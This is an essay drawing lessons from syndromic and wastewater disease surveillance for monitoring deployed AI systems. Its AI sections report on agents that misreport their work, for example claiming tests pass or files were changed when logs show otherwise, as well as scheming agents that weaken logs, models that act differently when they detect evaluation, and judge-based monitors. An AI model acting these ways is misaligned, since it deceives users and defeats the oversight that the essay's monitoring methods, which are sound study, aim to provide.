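# What Syndromic and Environmental Disease Surveillance Can Teach AI Behavior Monitoring

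## What disease surveillance does and what AI monitoring tries to do

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about a population to decide when to act. Health agencies use it to find outbreaks, follow known ones and check whether control measures worked. In AI monitoring, companies that build AI systems, along with some governments and outside researchers, search records of real use for signs that a system did something it should not have. Both groups look for rare events among a very large number of ordinary ones, using signals that only partly track those events. Public health researchers and agencies have done this for much longer and have written a good deal about where such searches fail.

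### Why agencies act before a diagnosis

Health departments traditionally find outbreaks by counting diagnoses. It takes time for a doctor to see a patient and order a test, for the laboratory to return a result, and for somebody to report it to the health department. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cites a study of shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, in which the typical case came to officials' attention 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected other people, who could have infected others.

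Sick people usually do something before they get a diagnosis, such as buying medicine, and early-warning systems try to detect it. *Syndromic Surveillance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the standard example, a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee in which a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. Sales of antidiarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak, but nobody was monitoring them. The example comes from hindsight, though, and sales can also jump because pharmacies have cut their prices.

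For some diseases, even a one-day delay matters. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates that a one-day delay in starting treatment early in such an outbreak can lead to thousands more deaths.

### Four kinds of surveillance

Syndromic surveillance monitors symptoms and other signs available before diagnosis, such as patients' complaints on arrival at an emergency department, calls to nurse hotlines, or school absences. In the United States, hospitals remove patients' identities from these records and send them to health departments, which pass them to a shared national platform. *About NSSP*, CDC's description of the national programme, reports that more than 7,500 facilities contribute data, including 85% of US emergency departments, often within 24 hours of a visit. The data arrive quickly because they are already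 collected for other purposes, but they are vague because many illnesses cause symptoms such as fever and cough.

Wastewater surveillance tests sewage for traces of pathogens shed by anyone connected to the sewer, whether or not they see a doctor or take a test. A positive sample shows that a pathogen is present in a community but doesn't identify who shed it. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes a US network that began in late 2020 with one target, the virus that causes COVID-19. The network grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population to more than 1,800 sites covering about 45%, and by the end of 2024 it accepted data on 31 targets.

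A sentinel network is a limited set of chosen sites that report in more detail than the rest of the population. The sites are often clinics, but the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) tests sewage from sentinel sites across the country for diseases such as COVID-19 and influenza. A program can therefore be both wastewater and sentinel surveillance, because the first term refers to what an agency samples and the second to where. A sentinel network provides detailed data at an affordable cost, but it may miss what happens far from its sites.

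Event-based surveillance uses unstructured reports, such as news stories, rumours, posts by the public and phone calls from doctors who have just seen something odd. There is usually no count to compare with last week's, so a person has to judge each report. The method has a respectable record, though it seems crude next to the other three. According to the review *Biosurveillance*, alert clinicians working with laboratory staff, rather than surveillance systems, identified both the first US cases of West Nile fever in 1999 and the anthrax cases of 2001.

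### The emergencies that paid for these systems

The anthrax attacks of autumn 2001 did more than anything else to spread syndromic surveillance. Weeks after September 11, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores, and 11 people in the United States developed the inhaled form of the disease. In *Early Warning*, Bunk counted at least five federally funded surveillance systems under development afterward. By May 2003 about 100 US sites had started syndromic surveillance, and the president's proposed 2005 budget included more than $100 million for a national system called BioSense. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, a retrospective by people who ran the equivalent English systems, traces the approach to the same fear of bioterrorism.

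The new systems would not have caught the attack that prompted them. Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues (2003), in *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, judged the outbreak too small and too geographically scattered to trigger a statistical alarm. Doctors instead identified cases through ordinary hospital care. For seven of the 11 patients, a culture taken on admission gave a presumptive diagnosis within 24 hours, and an emergency-room blood culture identified an eighth case. This doesn't refute the investment, which was meant to catch a larger attack, but the attack that prompted it offers no evidence that the method works.

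COVID-19 spurred the expansion of sewage testing, much as anthrax had spurred the use of emergency-room data. The federal government put more than $500 million of relief money into the US wastewater network between 2021 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). As of May 2026, Congress had provided no dedicated regular funding, and the programme was running on unspent pandemic money. Ladyzhets (2026) reported in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that a gap between CDC contracts was about to restrict the available COVID-19 data further.

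The pandemic also tested syndromic surveillance, with an ambiguous result. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* reports that emergency visits for COVID-like illness in 14 US counties with early local spread did not rise substantially before February 28, 2020. There may have been very few cases, or a modest number may have gone unnoticed among the usual winter coughs. The visit data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

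### From event to action

All four kinds of surveillance share a chain of steps. The clearest account is the CDC's 2004 evaluation framework, in which Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, lay out a timeline of ten milestones, from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. The milestones condense into seven links, and delay or loss can enter at each one:

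1. Event. A person meets the pathogen and, after an incubation period, falls ill. For the six anthrax patients of 2001 whose exposure date investigators knew, the median wait for symptoms was four days.
2. Trace. The illness leaves some mark that a system could pick up, such as a purchase or a visit to a doctor. The anthrax patients waited a median of three days after their first symptoms before seeking care. Someone who stays in bed and tells nobody leaves no trace in hospital data.
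3. Data collection. A shop till records a sale at once, while a clinic may write up a visit hours later and send its files weekly. For US wastewater in 2023 and 2024, the median time from taking a sample to uploading the result was seven days.
4. Analysis. Staff or software sort the records into categories and compare the count with a baseline, the count expected when nothing unusual is happening. Four of the anthrax patients saw a doctor early and went home with three different diagnoses among them, so a system could easily have filed the same disease in separate categories.
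5. Alert. The system signals that the count is unusual. It can do so only as often as somebody runs the analysis.
6. Investigation. Officials decide whether to collect new data. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that health departments typically wait a day or two first, to see whether the signal persists.
7. Action. Officials hand out antibiotics, warn doctors or vaccinate contacts. These measures can be expensive and controversial, and agreeing on them may take days or weeks.

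Delays add up along the chain, so saving an hour with a faster algorithm at link five matters little if the office then waits two days at link six. Each link can also lose cases. If each of the six links after the event passed on four in five of the cases it received, only about a quarter (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) would reach the end.

### Measuring how well a system works

Most of the usual measures come from a table with four cells, which sets what the system did against what was really happening.

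| | Outbreak under way | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A: true alarm | B: false alarm |
| No alert | C: missed outbreak | D: correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that the system detects, A/(A+C). Specificity is the share of harmless periods that it leaves unflagged, D/(B+D). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods that it flags, B/(B+D), which equals one minus specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correspond to real outbreaks, A/(A+B).

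Specificity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely when outbreaks are rare. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a hypothetical system in each of the roughly 3,000 US counties that gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. Each system has a specificity of 99.9%, but together they produce about three false alarms a day. If one real outbreak occurred each month and the systems always caught it, staff would face about 90 false alarms for each true one, a positive predictive value of around 1%. For bioterrorism, Buehler and colleagues accept in the 2004 framework that the predictive value will stay near zero as long as attacks are extremely unlikely.

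Timeliness, which is not in the table, is the delay between the start of an event and its detection, although the 2004 framework measures the delay until an intervention begins. Timeliness trades off against the other measures. An agency that waits for a week of data instead of a day's can tell real outbreaks from noise more reliably, but it learns of them later. Lowering the alert threshold catches more outbreaks but also produces more false alarms.

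Cell C is the hardest to fill in because a system doesn't record what it missed. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires a second, independent source of information. Health departments have often skipped even the easier measurements. Sosin and DeThomasis's *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance* reviewed the abstracts from a 2003 national conference. Of the 35 that described evaluations of a system, only 37% mentioned the system's signals, 20% addressed timeliness, and none estimated whether early detection had improved anyone's health.

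### Detecting a case and detecting an outbreak

The CDC guidelines define a surveillance system's sensitivity both as the share of sick people it detects and as its ability to detect outbreaks through changes in the number of cases. Predictive value is also defined for both cases and outbreaks, and a system can do well by one definition and poorly by the other.

Case detection works especially well for polio because sudden limp paralysis is uncommon and serious. Health workers treat a single patient with it as a suspected polio case and investigate at once. The search for more victims of the anthrax letters was also a search for single cases. *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002) describes how hospitals serving 6.7 million people in and around New Jersey reported 240,160 visits in about eight weeks. These included 464 patients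 with possible inhalational anthrax, and staff followed up 214 of them.

Most syndromic systems look for outbreak patterns. In Sosin and DeThomasis's review, 95% of the full systems did this, and the other 5% looked for individual cases. An outbreak system can record every patient and still miss an outbreak. In one simulation based on flu symptoms at a typical urban hospital, nine extra cases over two days, three times the daily average, had only about a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. A system that records only a small share of cases can still follow a trend well if that share stays about the same. When an alarm does go off, the system can't identify the extra patients, so if 55 people arrive when 50 were expected, investigators have to look at all 55.

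### What AI monitors look at

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text or other output in response to a request. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, edit files or send messages over many steps with little supervision. Deployment means real use of a model or agent, as opposed to testing, and includes use inside the company that built it. Each session can leave a transcript of the messages, the actions taken and, where the company keeps it, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The transcript is the trace in the chain. Software writes it automatically, so a link that takes days in public health can take almost no time in AI monitoring.

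Misaligned behaviour is action by an AI system that conflicts with what its developer or user intends. For example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent deletes the test that revealed the fault and reports success. Anyone who reads the transcript can see this misalignment. Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as when an agent does its assigned work well while quietly weakening the logs that would expose its other actions. Scheming is harder to detect because the agent is trying to hide it.

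Access to transcripts is uneven. A developer can in principle read what passes through its own servers, within the limits of its privacy promises, but it sees nothing when others run a downloadable model on their own machines. A business that builds a product on a model sees that product's sessions. A user sees one conversation, often without the model's underlying reasoning. Outsiders, including most researchers and regulators, see only the transcripts that others choose to share with them.

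*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) outlines a working system in which OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review the sessions of coding agents inside the company. The model acts as a judge, a language model that reads transcripts and labels them against written criteria. It checks both tool use and reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious sessions to people. The system thus covers the chain from data collection to investigation. It is a form of case detection, closer to searching for polio than to counting emergency visits. Because the review happens after a session ends, it can prevent the next incident but cannot stop the one it finds.

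Practice elsewhere is less settled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew on three workshops and a literature review for a report on monitoring AI systems after release. It found repeated calls for guidance, even for basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

Developers also test models before release. Testers have the advantage of choosing the task, knowing what a good answer looks like and being able to run the same task again. But a test covers few sessions compared with real use. If a behaviour appears once in a million sessions, a test of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of showing it, while in a service that handles ten million sessions a day it would appear about ten times daily. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. Monitoring real use avoids the first problem and reduces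 the second. However, it has no known correct answers to compare against, and any harm it finds has already happened.

### The question in two parts

The chain and the four-cell table carry over easily from disease surveillance to AI monitoring because neither depends on anything about microbes. The distinction between a case and an outbreak also carries over. AI monitors need it because one transcript that shows an agent disabling its logs calls for a different response from a slow rise in agents that exaggerate their results.

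The second part covers which features of disease surveillance depend on facts about disease that don't hold for AI. A virus enters the sewer whether or not anyone tests the water, but a scheming model might behave differently when observed. A blood culture can give a presumptive diagnosis of anthrax within a day, and further testing can confirm it. There is no such laboratory test for an AI system's intentions. Infection passes from person to person, so finding one case early can prevent the next, whereas a flaw in a model reaches all its users at once. If a surveillance method relies on one of these facts, its record against disease is weak evidence that it will work on AI.

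## Defining a case before there is a diagnosis

Every count in a surveillance system depends on a case definition, the written criteria for including an observation. If a disease has a laboratory test, the definition can name the test. Syndromic surveillance counts people before any test result exists, so its definitions have to be based on the few words that a patient or nurse supplies on arrival.

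### From a patient's words to a daily count

Syndromic surveillance usually relies on the chief complaint, a short note of why the patient came, which hospital staff type in or choose from a menu. New York City's hospitals send these notes to the health department every day, and a program there scans them for keywords. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes how the program allows for misspellings, abbreviations and negations, since "no fever" should not count as fever. If a note mentions both fever and a cough, the visit goes into the category "influenza-like illness". Analysts then check whether the day's total for that category is unusual.

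Much of the work goes into exceptions. According to *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system*, analysts working on the city's injury categories added "gsw" for gunshot wound and excluded "bloodshot", so that red eyes would not be counted as gunshot injuries. Bouchouar, Hetman and Hanley (2021), in *Development and validation of an automated emergency department-based syndromic surveillance system*, describe a smaller system in Yukon, in northern Canada, that combines the complaint with the triage nurse's notes and the discharge diagnosis. After checking its first results, they added "N&V" for nausea and vomiting, and "denies" to mark symptoms the patient did not have.

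Systems also differ in how many categories one visit can enter. *Modeling acute respiratory illness during the 2007 San Diego wildland fires* reports that San Diego County put "cough with fever" into three categories (fever, influenza-like illness and respiratory). In *Monitoring the Impact of Influenza by Age*, Olson, Heffernan and colleagues (2007) used an older New York scheme that allowed only one category and gave respiratory keywords precedence over fever. Either rule works within one city, but the two cities' fever totals do not measure the same thing.

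Definitions also go out of date. Yukon's first definition of COVID-19 mainly matched visits that mentioned breathlessness, cough or fever together with travel or a country where the virus was spreading. Yukon added other symptoms, including loss of taste or smell, for visits from April 16, 2020.

### Broad and narrow definitions of flu

Olson and colleagues counted flu in two ways among 13.3 million emergency visits in New York between late 2001 and mid-2006. A broad "fever and respiratory" category included 2.3 million visits, while a narrow definition, which required a flu keyword or a fever with a cough or sore throat, included 260,000.

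Measuring what a broader definition gains and loses requires laboratory results for the same people, which *Performance of Symptom-Based Case Definitions to Identify Influenza Virus Infection* reports for pregnant women in middle-income countries. The World Health Organization's definition, which requires a measured fever, identified 16% of the women who had influenza (sensitivity) and correctly excluded 98% of those who did not (specificity). Accepting a woman's own report of fever raised sensitivity to 25% and lowered specificity to 95%. Accepting chills as well doubled the original sensitivity to 32% but lowered specificity to 91%, which means the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 9%.

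New York had run its system since 2001 but could not check it against individual patients until the 2009–10 pandemic season. In *Evaluating the New York City Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance for Monitoring Influenza*, Westheimer, Paladini and colleagues (2012) then linked emergency visits at five hospitals to laboratory reports, dated within three days of the visit, for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes similar symptoms. A visit could be counted in more than one category.

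| Category | Share of 466 influenza cases | Share of 1,017 RSV cases |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness (narrow) | 15% | 11% |
| Fever/flu (broad) | 56% | 42% |
| Respiratory | 35% | 53% |

The narrow category missed 85% of the influenza cases. Westheimer and colleagues still prefer it for tracking flu because it includes fewer patients with other viruses, but it includes fewer patients of every kind. The ratio of the influenza share to the RSV share is about 1.4 for the narrow category and 1.3 for the broad one, so narrowing the definition barely helped distinguish the two viruses.

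They also calculated a specificity of 90% for the narrow category, from 1,992 patients admitted to hospital, of whom 167 had influenza. By these figures, roughly 13% of the inpatients with the flu-like label had influenza, against 8% of those without it. Patients with and without influenza were hard to tell apart in this group because nurses had picked them for testing on the basis of fever and respiratory symptoms. Across the city, only 2.7% of emergency visits received the label, so its specificity among all visitors must have been about 97% or higher.

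The narrow category was weak at identifying patients, but it followed the epidemic closely. Its citywide counts had a correlation of 0.92 with laboratory reports of influenza, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, it caught a larger share of cases in November and December than in February and March, and it caught none of the 15 influenza patients aged 65 or over, an age group that often arrives without mentioning a fever. If an epidemic moved from the young to the old, the category's count could fall while the number of sick people rose.

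### How later results correct the syndrome

Analysts can use laboratory results to tell which disease is causing a rise in symptoms. Olson and colleagues found that visits by children under five rose before influenza arrived, during weeks when RSV was dominant. Anyone using the visit counts alone would have dated the flu season too early. The researchers therefore attributed extra visits to influenza only in periods when the city's laboratories were detecting it.

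Later diagnoses also help analysts rewrite the rules. In Yukon, two epidemiologists compared flagged visits with the diagnosis codes the hospital later assigned. Of the 572 "abdominal pain" visits flagged by the stomach-illness rules, only 20% were related to a stomach infection. Bouchouar and colleagues dropped that complaint and several related terms, which cut the flagged visits from 601 to 316 and raised the positive predictive value from 49% to 79%. By those figures, the change removed about 240 false flags and lost about 45 real cases. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they measured it on the same records they had used to find the faults. They also reviewed only flagged visits, so they could not tell how many cases the system missed.

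An agency can validate a definition without linking individual records. In *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections*, Baum, Dörre and colleagues (2025) left abdominal pain out of the German definition for the same reason as in Yukon. They then compared weekly totals from seven emergency departments with official, mostly laboratory-confirmed notifications of four gut infections. The correlation was 0.73, with the emergency counts a week ahead. For patients over 80, it was only 0.22.

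Laboratory data also have gaps. Westheimer and colleagues point out that doctors may skip the test when flu is widespread and treatment is urgent. But a test detects the virus while a keyword rule matches what somebody typed, so the two tend to go wrong for different reasons. This makes laboratory data useful for correcting the keyword rule, and AI monitoring needs a similarly independent check.

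### Worsening mood as a syndrome

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses users' reactions to find misalignment. Judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this, for cases where the user's mood got worse. They then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain the change, quoted the evidence and grouped the results into themes. Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

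A user's worsening mood is close to a syndrome because it appears before anyone has worked out what went wrong, and because many different faults produce it. One user in Sheahan's examples grew frustrated after waiting hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do. Another lost data to a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows because of a careless guess about an ambiguous request. A third was tired of reading the same follow-up offer in eight replies in a row. The judges saw a similar sign in all three cases. In a fourth case, the sign was unrelated to the fault. The distress was in messages that the user wanted rewritten to ask somebody for money, and the judge that looked into it found a possible scam.

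A twofold difference is modest, not much larger than the difference between New York inpatients with and without the flu-like label. Sheahan gives the ratio but not the rates behind it, nor the share of conversations in which mood worsened. If that share were one in ten, a search limited to those conversations would cover only about 18% of all violations. Such a search is good enough for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, which was Sheahan's aim, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how common any of them are.

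Sheahan also tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and attempts by people to provoke failures. Each judge scored the severity of any misalignment from 0 to 7, and human experts supplied the reference scores. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than the still older o1, both on severity and on F1, a score that combines positive predictive value with sensitivity. Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models do, and the ranking supports that. The scores would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where problems are much rarer than in the test set, so a larger share of flags would be false.

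The judges also compared conversations with different models and found known differences, such as GPT-5 sounding less warm than GPT-4o. Sheahan calls this a strong sanity check because the results match release notes and social media comments. This check is weaker than Germany's comparison with laboratory notifications, because social media comments are also users' reactions.

### When the user is content

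A user who doesn't know they have been deceived has no reason to be upset about it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, includes a person who learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed it. Searching the original session for signs that the user's mood was worsening would probably have found nothing.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied programming sessions in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about the problem, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Because every case began with a challenge, we cannot apply the 40% to false reports that users believed.

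Users sometimes like harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that showed signs of "disempowerment", in which the AI's influence distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user's beliefs about reality had actually become distorted. Ratings were well below average when the user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, which suggests that people sometimes recognise the harm, perhaps after acting on it.

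New York's flu-like category was similarly poor at detecting influenza in older patients, but influenza does not become harder to detect as it gets better at causing disease. Deception does, because a more convincing false report produces a weaker sign. A company that monitored only its users' mood could mistake a fall in complaints for progress when its models had become better at hiding failures.

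### A standard record for AI advice

Monitors of AI behavior use different criteria, so their counts cannot simply be added together. OpenAI's judges apply OpenAI's rules, the research lab Transluce gives its judges its own rubrics, and the Loss of Control Observatory has its own scoring scale. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a common record for one setting, in which a professional such as a doctor, lender or lawyer consults an AI system.

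The record has eight fields, illustrated here with an invented mortgage case. A loan officer asks whether to approve an application (the mission). The AI recommends rejection (the conclusion) because the applicant has a short employment history (the justification). A judge rates the harm from a wrong answer as medium (the risk level). It finds that the recommendation follows the lender's policy (policy alignment) but that research offers little support for the stated reason (evidential alignment). The officer contests the recommendation (the override) and, after giving the AI more context, exports a revised recommendation of conditional approval (the corrective option). The risk level and the two alignment scores each have three grades with written descriptions. Low policy alignment, for example, means the conclusion contradicts the applicable policy.

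The current version, which AI & Society accepted in July 2026, includes a small trial. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57 treatment plans twice. The plans were for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, each with one plan from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. Agreement between the two rounds was good for policy alignment (0.83) and evidential alignment (0.77), on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.16 for risk level, largely because Gemini had put nearly every case in the top grade, which left little variation to measure.

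The trial therefore supports only the claim that a judge with fixed instructions roughly repeats its own scores. Tempest-Walters leaves three larger questions to future work: whether independent experts would agree with the scores, whether the judge stays reliable at scale, and whether low scores predict harm. There is already reason to doubt that experts would agree, because the judge gave the specialists' plans the same average score for evidence as GPT-3.5's and a lower one than GPT-4's. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' terse explanations and their reliance on knowledge outside the guideline the judge was using.

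The proposal's precedent is cholesterol testing, where a CDC programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. But a blood sample contains a definite amount of cholesterol, so a laboratory's result can be wrong. Nobody has yet established an equivalent reference method for "evidential alignment". The proposal's fields also suit advice better than action, because none of them records what an agent did, which is the main thing to know about an agent that edits files or sends messages.

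### One behaviour, two definitions

False reports of success are a good test of how to define a case for agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) look for final responses that report work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, a criterion that "requires no inference about intent." The same idea can yield both a narrow and a broad case definition.

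- Narrow: the final report states that the agent carried out a specific action, and the log shows that it did not.
- Broad: the final report gives the impression that the work is more complete or better checked than the log establishes, whether through a false statement, an unsupported one or an omission.

Here are both definitions applied to three invented transcripts.

| | Task | Log | Final report | Narrow | Broad |
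|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fix a date error and run the tests | One edit, no test run | "Fixed, and all tests pass" | Case | Case |
| B | Check 40 contracts for an expired clause | 31 contracts opened | Lists six faulty contracts and does not mention the nine unopened ones | Not a case | Case |
| C | Rename a function throughout a project | Bulk replacement ran without errors, no search afterwards | "All uses renamed", which is true | Not a case | Case |

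A user would want to know about A and B, while C is harmless. The broad definition catches A and B but also flags C, while the narrow one avoids that false alarm but misses B. Rewriting the broad definition to accept the normal result of any command that ran without errors would exclude C. But it might also exclude cases like the one Yang and colleagues describe, in which an agent successfully uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Yukon's epidemiologists made the same kind of trade-off when they dropped abdominal pain from their definition.

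The choice of definition can reverse a comparison between models. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models file-review tasks, and in 68% of 1,140 runs the agent did not open every file. Of those incomplete runs, 53% explicitly claimed a complete review, and 80% either claimed one or didn't mention the gap. Under a narrow definition that counts only explicit false claims, Grok-4.6 looks far better than Claude Opus 5, at 10% of incomplete runs compared with 59%. Under a broad definition that also counts runs that didn't mention the gap, Grok looks worse, at 76% compared with 59%, because it usually left the gap unmentioned and Opus never did.

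Written criteria also seem to make judges more accurate. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of agents' reports with the records behind them and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, meaning claims that were false or unsupported by the records. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right. With instructions based on a detailed classification of such claims, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. Some of the gain may come from the more structured procedure, and the people who labelled the claims had also devised the classification.

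### What could confirm a case

For behaviour, the best candidate for a confirmatory test is a record that the agent's wording cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues used the log of tool calls to establish which files had reached the agent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used the final state of the database in simulated customer service, where an agent might announce a refund that was never recorded. Models that judged from the transcript alone were a poor substitute because confident closing language misled them. Advani tried five, none of them among the newest, with several sets of instructions, and the best result was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones.

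Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims. Checking them against records left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish what state the work had been in. In a separate sample of 435 reports, chosen without regard to complaints, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim.

Intent is much harder to confirm. Suppose the agent in transcript A read a note from an earlier session that the tests had passed, and mistook it for a current result. That would be an error, whereas skipping the tests and writing what the user hoped to read would be deception. The two sessions could look identical in a log that records only actions.

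Investigators can use other evidence, but each kind has a weakness. The agent's written reasoning may reveal a plan, but models can produce plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached a decision. An admission is also weak evidence, because a model may agree with any user who accuses it. The agents in Yang and colleagues' cases conceded that a claim was wrong, which does not explain why they made it. An investigator could also rerun the task many times and tell the agent in half the runs that somebody will check the log. Fewer false claims in those runs would suggest that the agent responds to the risk of being caught. However, an honest but careless agent might also take more care after the warning, and a model that recognised the rerun as a test might behave well in every run.

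AI monitors can therefore define cases by observable signs, as syndromic surveillance does, and they can often confirm from logs that the behaviour occurred. They should record intent separately from the case definition, as unknown unless an investigation finds more. If the criteria included "deception", the daily count would mix observed behaviour with judges' guesses about motive, and no later test could separate the two.

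## Detecting an outbreak in daily counts

After analysts use a case definition to turn patients' complaints into a daily count, they have to decide whether today's count is unusually high. Epidemiologists call this aberration detection. An analyst estimates a baseline from earlier days, sets a threshold above it, and raises an alarm if today's count exceeds the threshold. The methods differ mainly in how much history they use and whether they allow for regular patterns such as weekends and flu seasons.

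### A threshold from one week of data

Before 2001, most statistical methods needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters, health departments wanted methods they could use immediately. The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) includes three that need little more than a week of data. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) lists them from least to most sensitive as C1, C2 and C3.

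C1 compares today with the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) / standard deviation of those 7 days

The standard deviation measures how far the daily counts typically lie from their mean. C1 raises an alarm when the result is above 3.

Suppose the last seven counts were 20, 22, 19, 21, 23, 20 and 22. Their mean is 21, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 12. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.41. The threshold is therefore 21 + 3 × 1.41, or about 25.2, so a count of 26 or more patients would raise an alarm.

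Now suppose that an outbreak pushes the count up by one patient a day, starting with 23 on day 8.

| Day | Count | Mean of previous 7 days | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23 | 21.0 | 1.41 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 21.7 | 1.80 | 27.1 |
| 12 | 27 | 23.3 | 1.98 | 29.2 |
| 14 | 29 | 25.0 | 2.16 | 31.5 |
| 21 | 36 | 32.0 | 2.16 | 38.5 |

C1 never raises an alarm, although by day 21 the count is 71% above the original mean. Each day's extra patients enter the next day's baseline and increase both its mean and its standard deviation. From day 14 on, C1 stays at 1.85. It would settle at the same value if the count rose by ten patients a day, because a steeper slope increases the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

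C2 uses the same formula but leaves out the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. In this example it just passes 3 on days 11 and 13, then settles at 2.78. An analyst who dismissed those two marginal alarms would get no others. C3 adds up the recent excess:

C3 = the sum, over today and the two days before, of max(0, C2 − 1)

It raises an alarm above 2. On the steady slope it settles at 5.3, so it would keep signalling.

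A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward for as long as it lasts:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + (today's count − mean) / standard deviation − k)

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* used a limit of 2. In the example, with k = 1 and the first week's mean and standard deviation held fixed, S climbs from 0.4 to 1.5 to 3.4. It passes the limit of 2 on day 10, at 25 patients, a count that would not have raised an alarm by itself. However, the fixed baseline has to stay correct, because ordinary flu cases will raise S just as readily when flu season arrives.

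### Using several years of data

Health agencies with long records can estimate what is normal for the time of year. Farrington and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in 1996. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, describe a later version, which English officials run on weekly counts, usually with five years of history. It models the expected count μ in week t as:

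log μ = θ + βt + δ

Here θ sets the general level, β is the long-term trend and δ adjusts for the season. The model assumes that the variance is φ times the mean, where φ can be greater than 1, because disease reports usually vary more than independent chance events would. It also gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old epidemic doesn't hide a new one.

The method then sets an upper threshold U that an ordinary week would exceed only rarely. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives the usual probability as 0.005. The exceedance score measures how far the observed count has moved from the expected count towards that threshold:

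X = (observed − expected) / (U − expected)

A score of 1 or more flags the week. If the model expects 40 cases and the threshold is 55, a week with 58 cases scores (58 − 40)/(55 − 40), or 1.2. The score has no units, so analysts can use it to rank hundreds of diseases.

All these methods analyze one series at a time. A spatial scan statistic looks for clusters on a map. Software moves a circle of varying size across the city, compares the cases inside it with the number expected there, and shuffles or simulates the data many times to see how often chance alone produces as strong a cluster. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) extended this to clusters in both space and time, using only case numbers. As *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina* explains, this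 version automatically removes weekly and seasonal cycles because it takes each day's total across all areas as given. For the same reason, it cannot detect a rise that affects every area equally.

### How many outbreaks the methods detect

In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (2007), Jackson, Baer and colleagues tested six methods on records from nine emergency departments in Seattle and the surrounding King County. They created 310 artificial outbreaks from combinations of five shapes, seven durations (1 to 32 days) and ten sizes (5 to 50 extra patients). They added each to four real series of daily counts, starting on every other day of 2004. For a fair comparison, they tuned every method to raise an average of one alert per 100 days on the unaltered data. They avoided calling this a false alarm rate because the unaltered data must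 have contained some real outbreaks, including winter flu.

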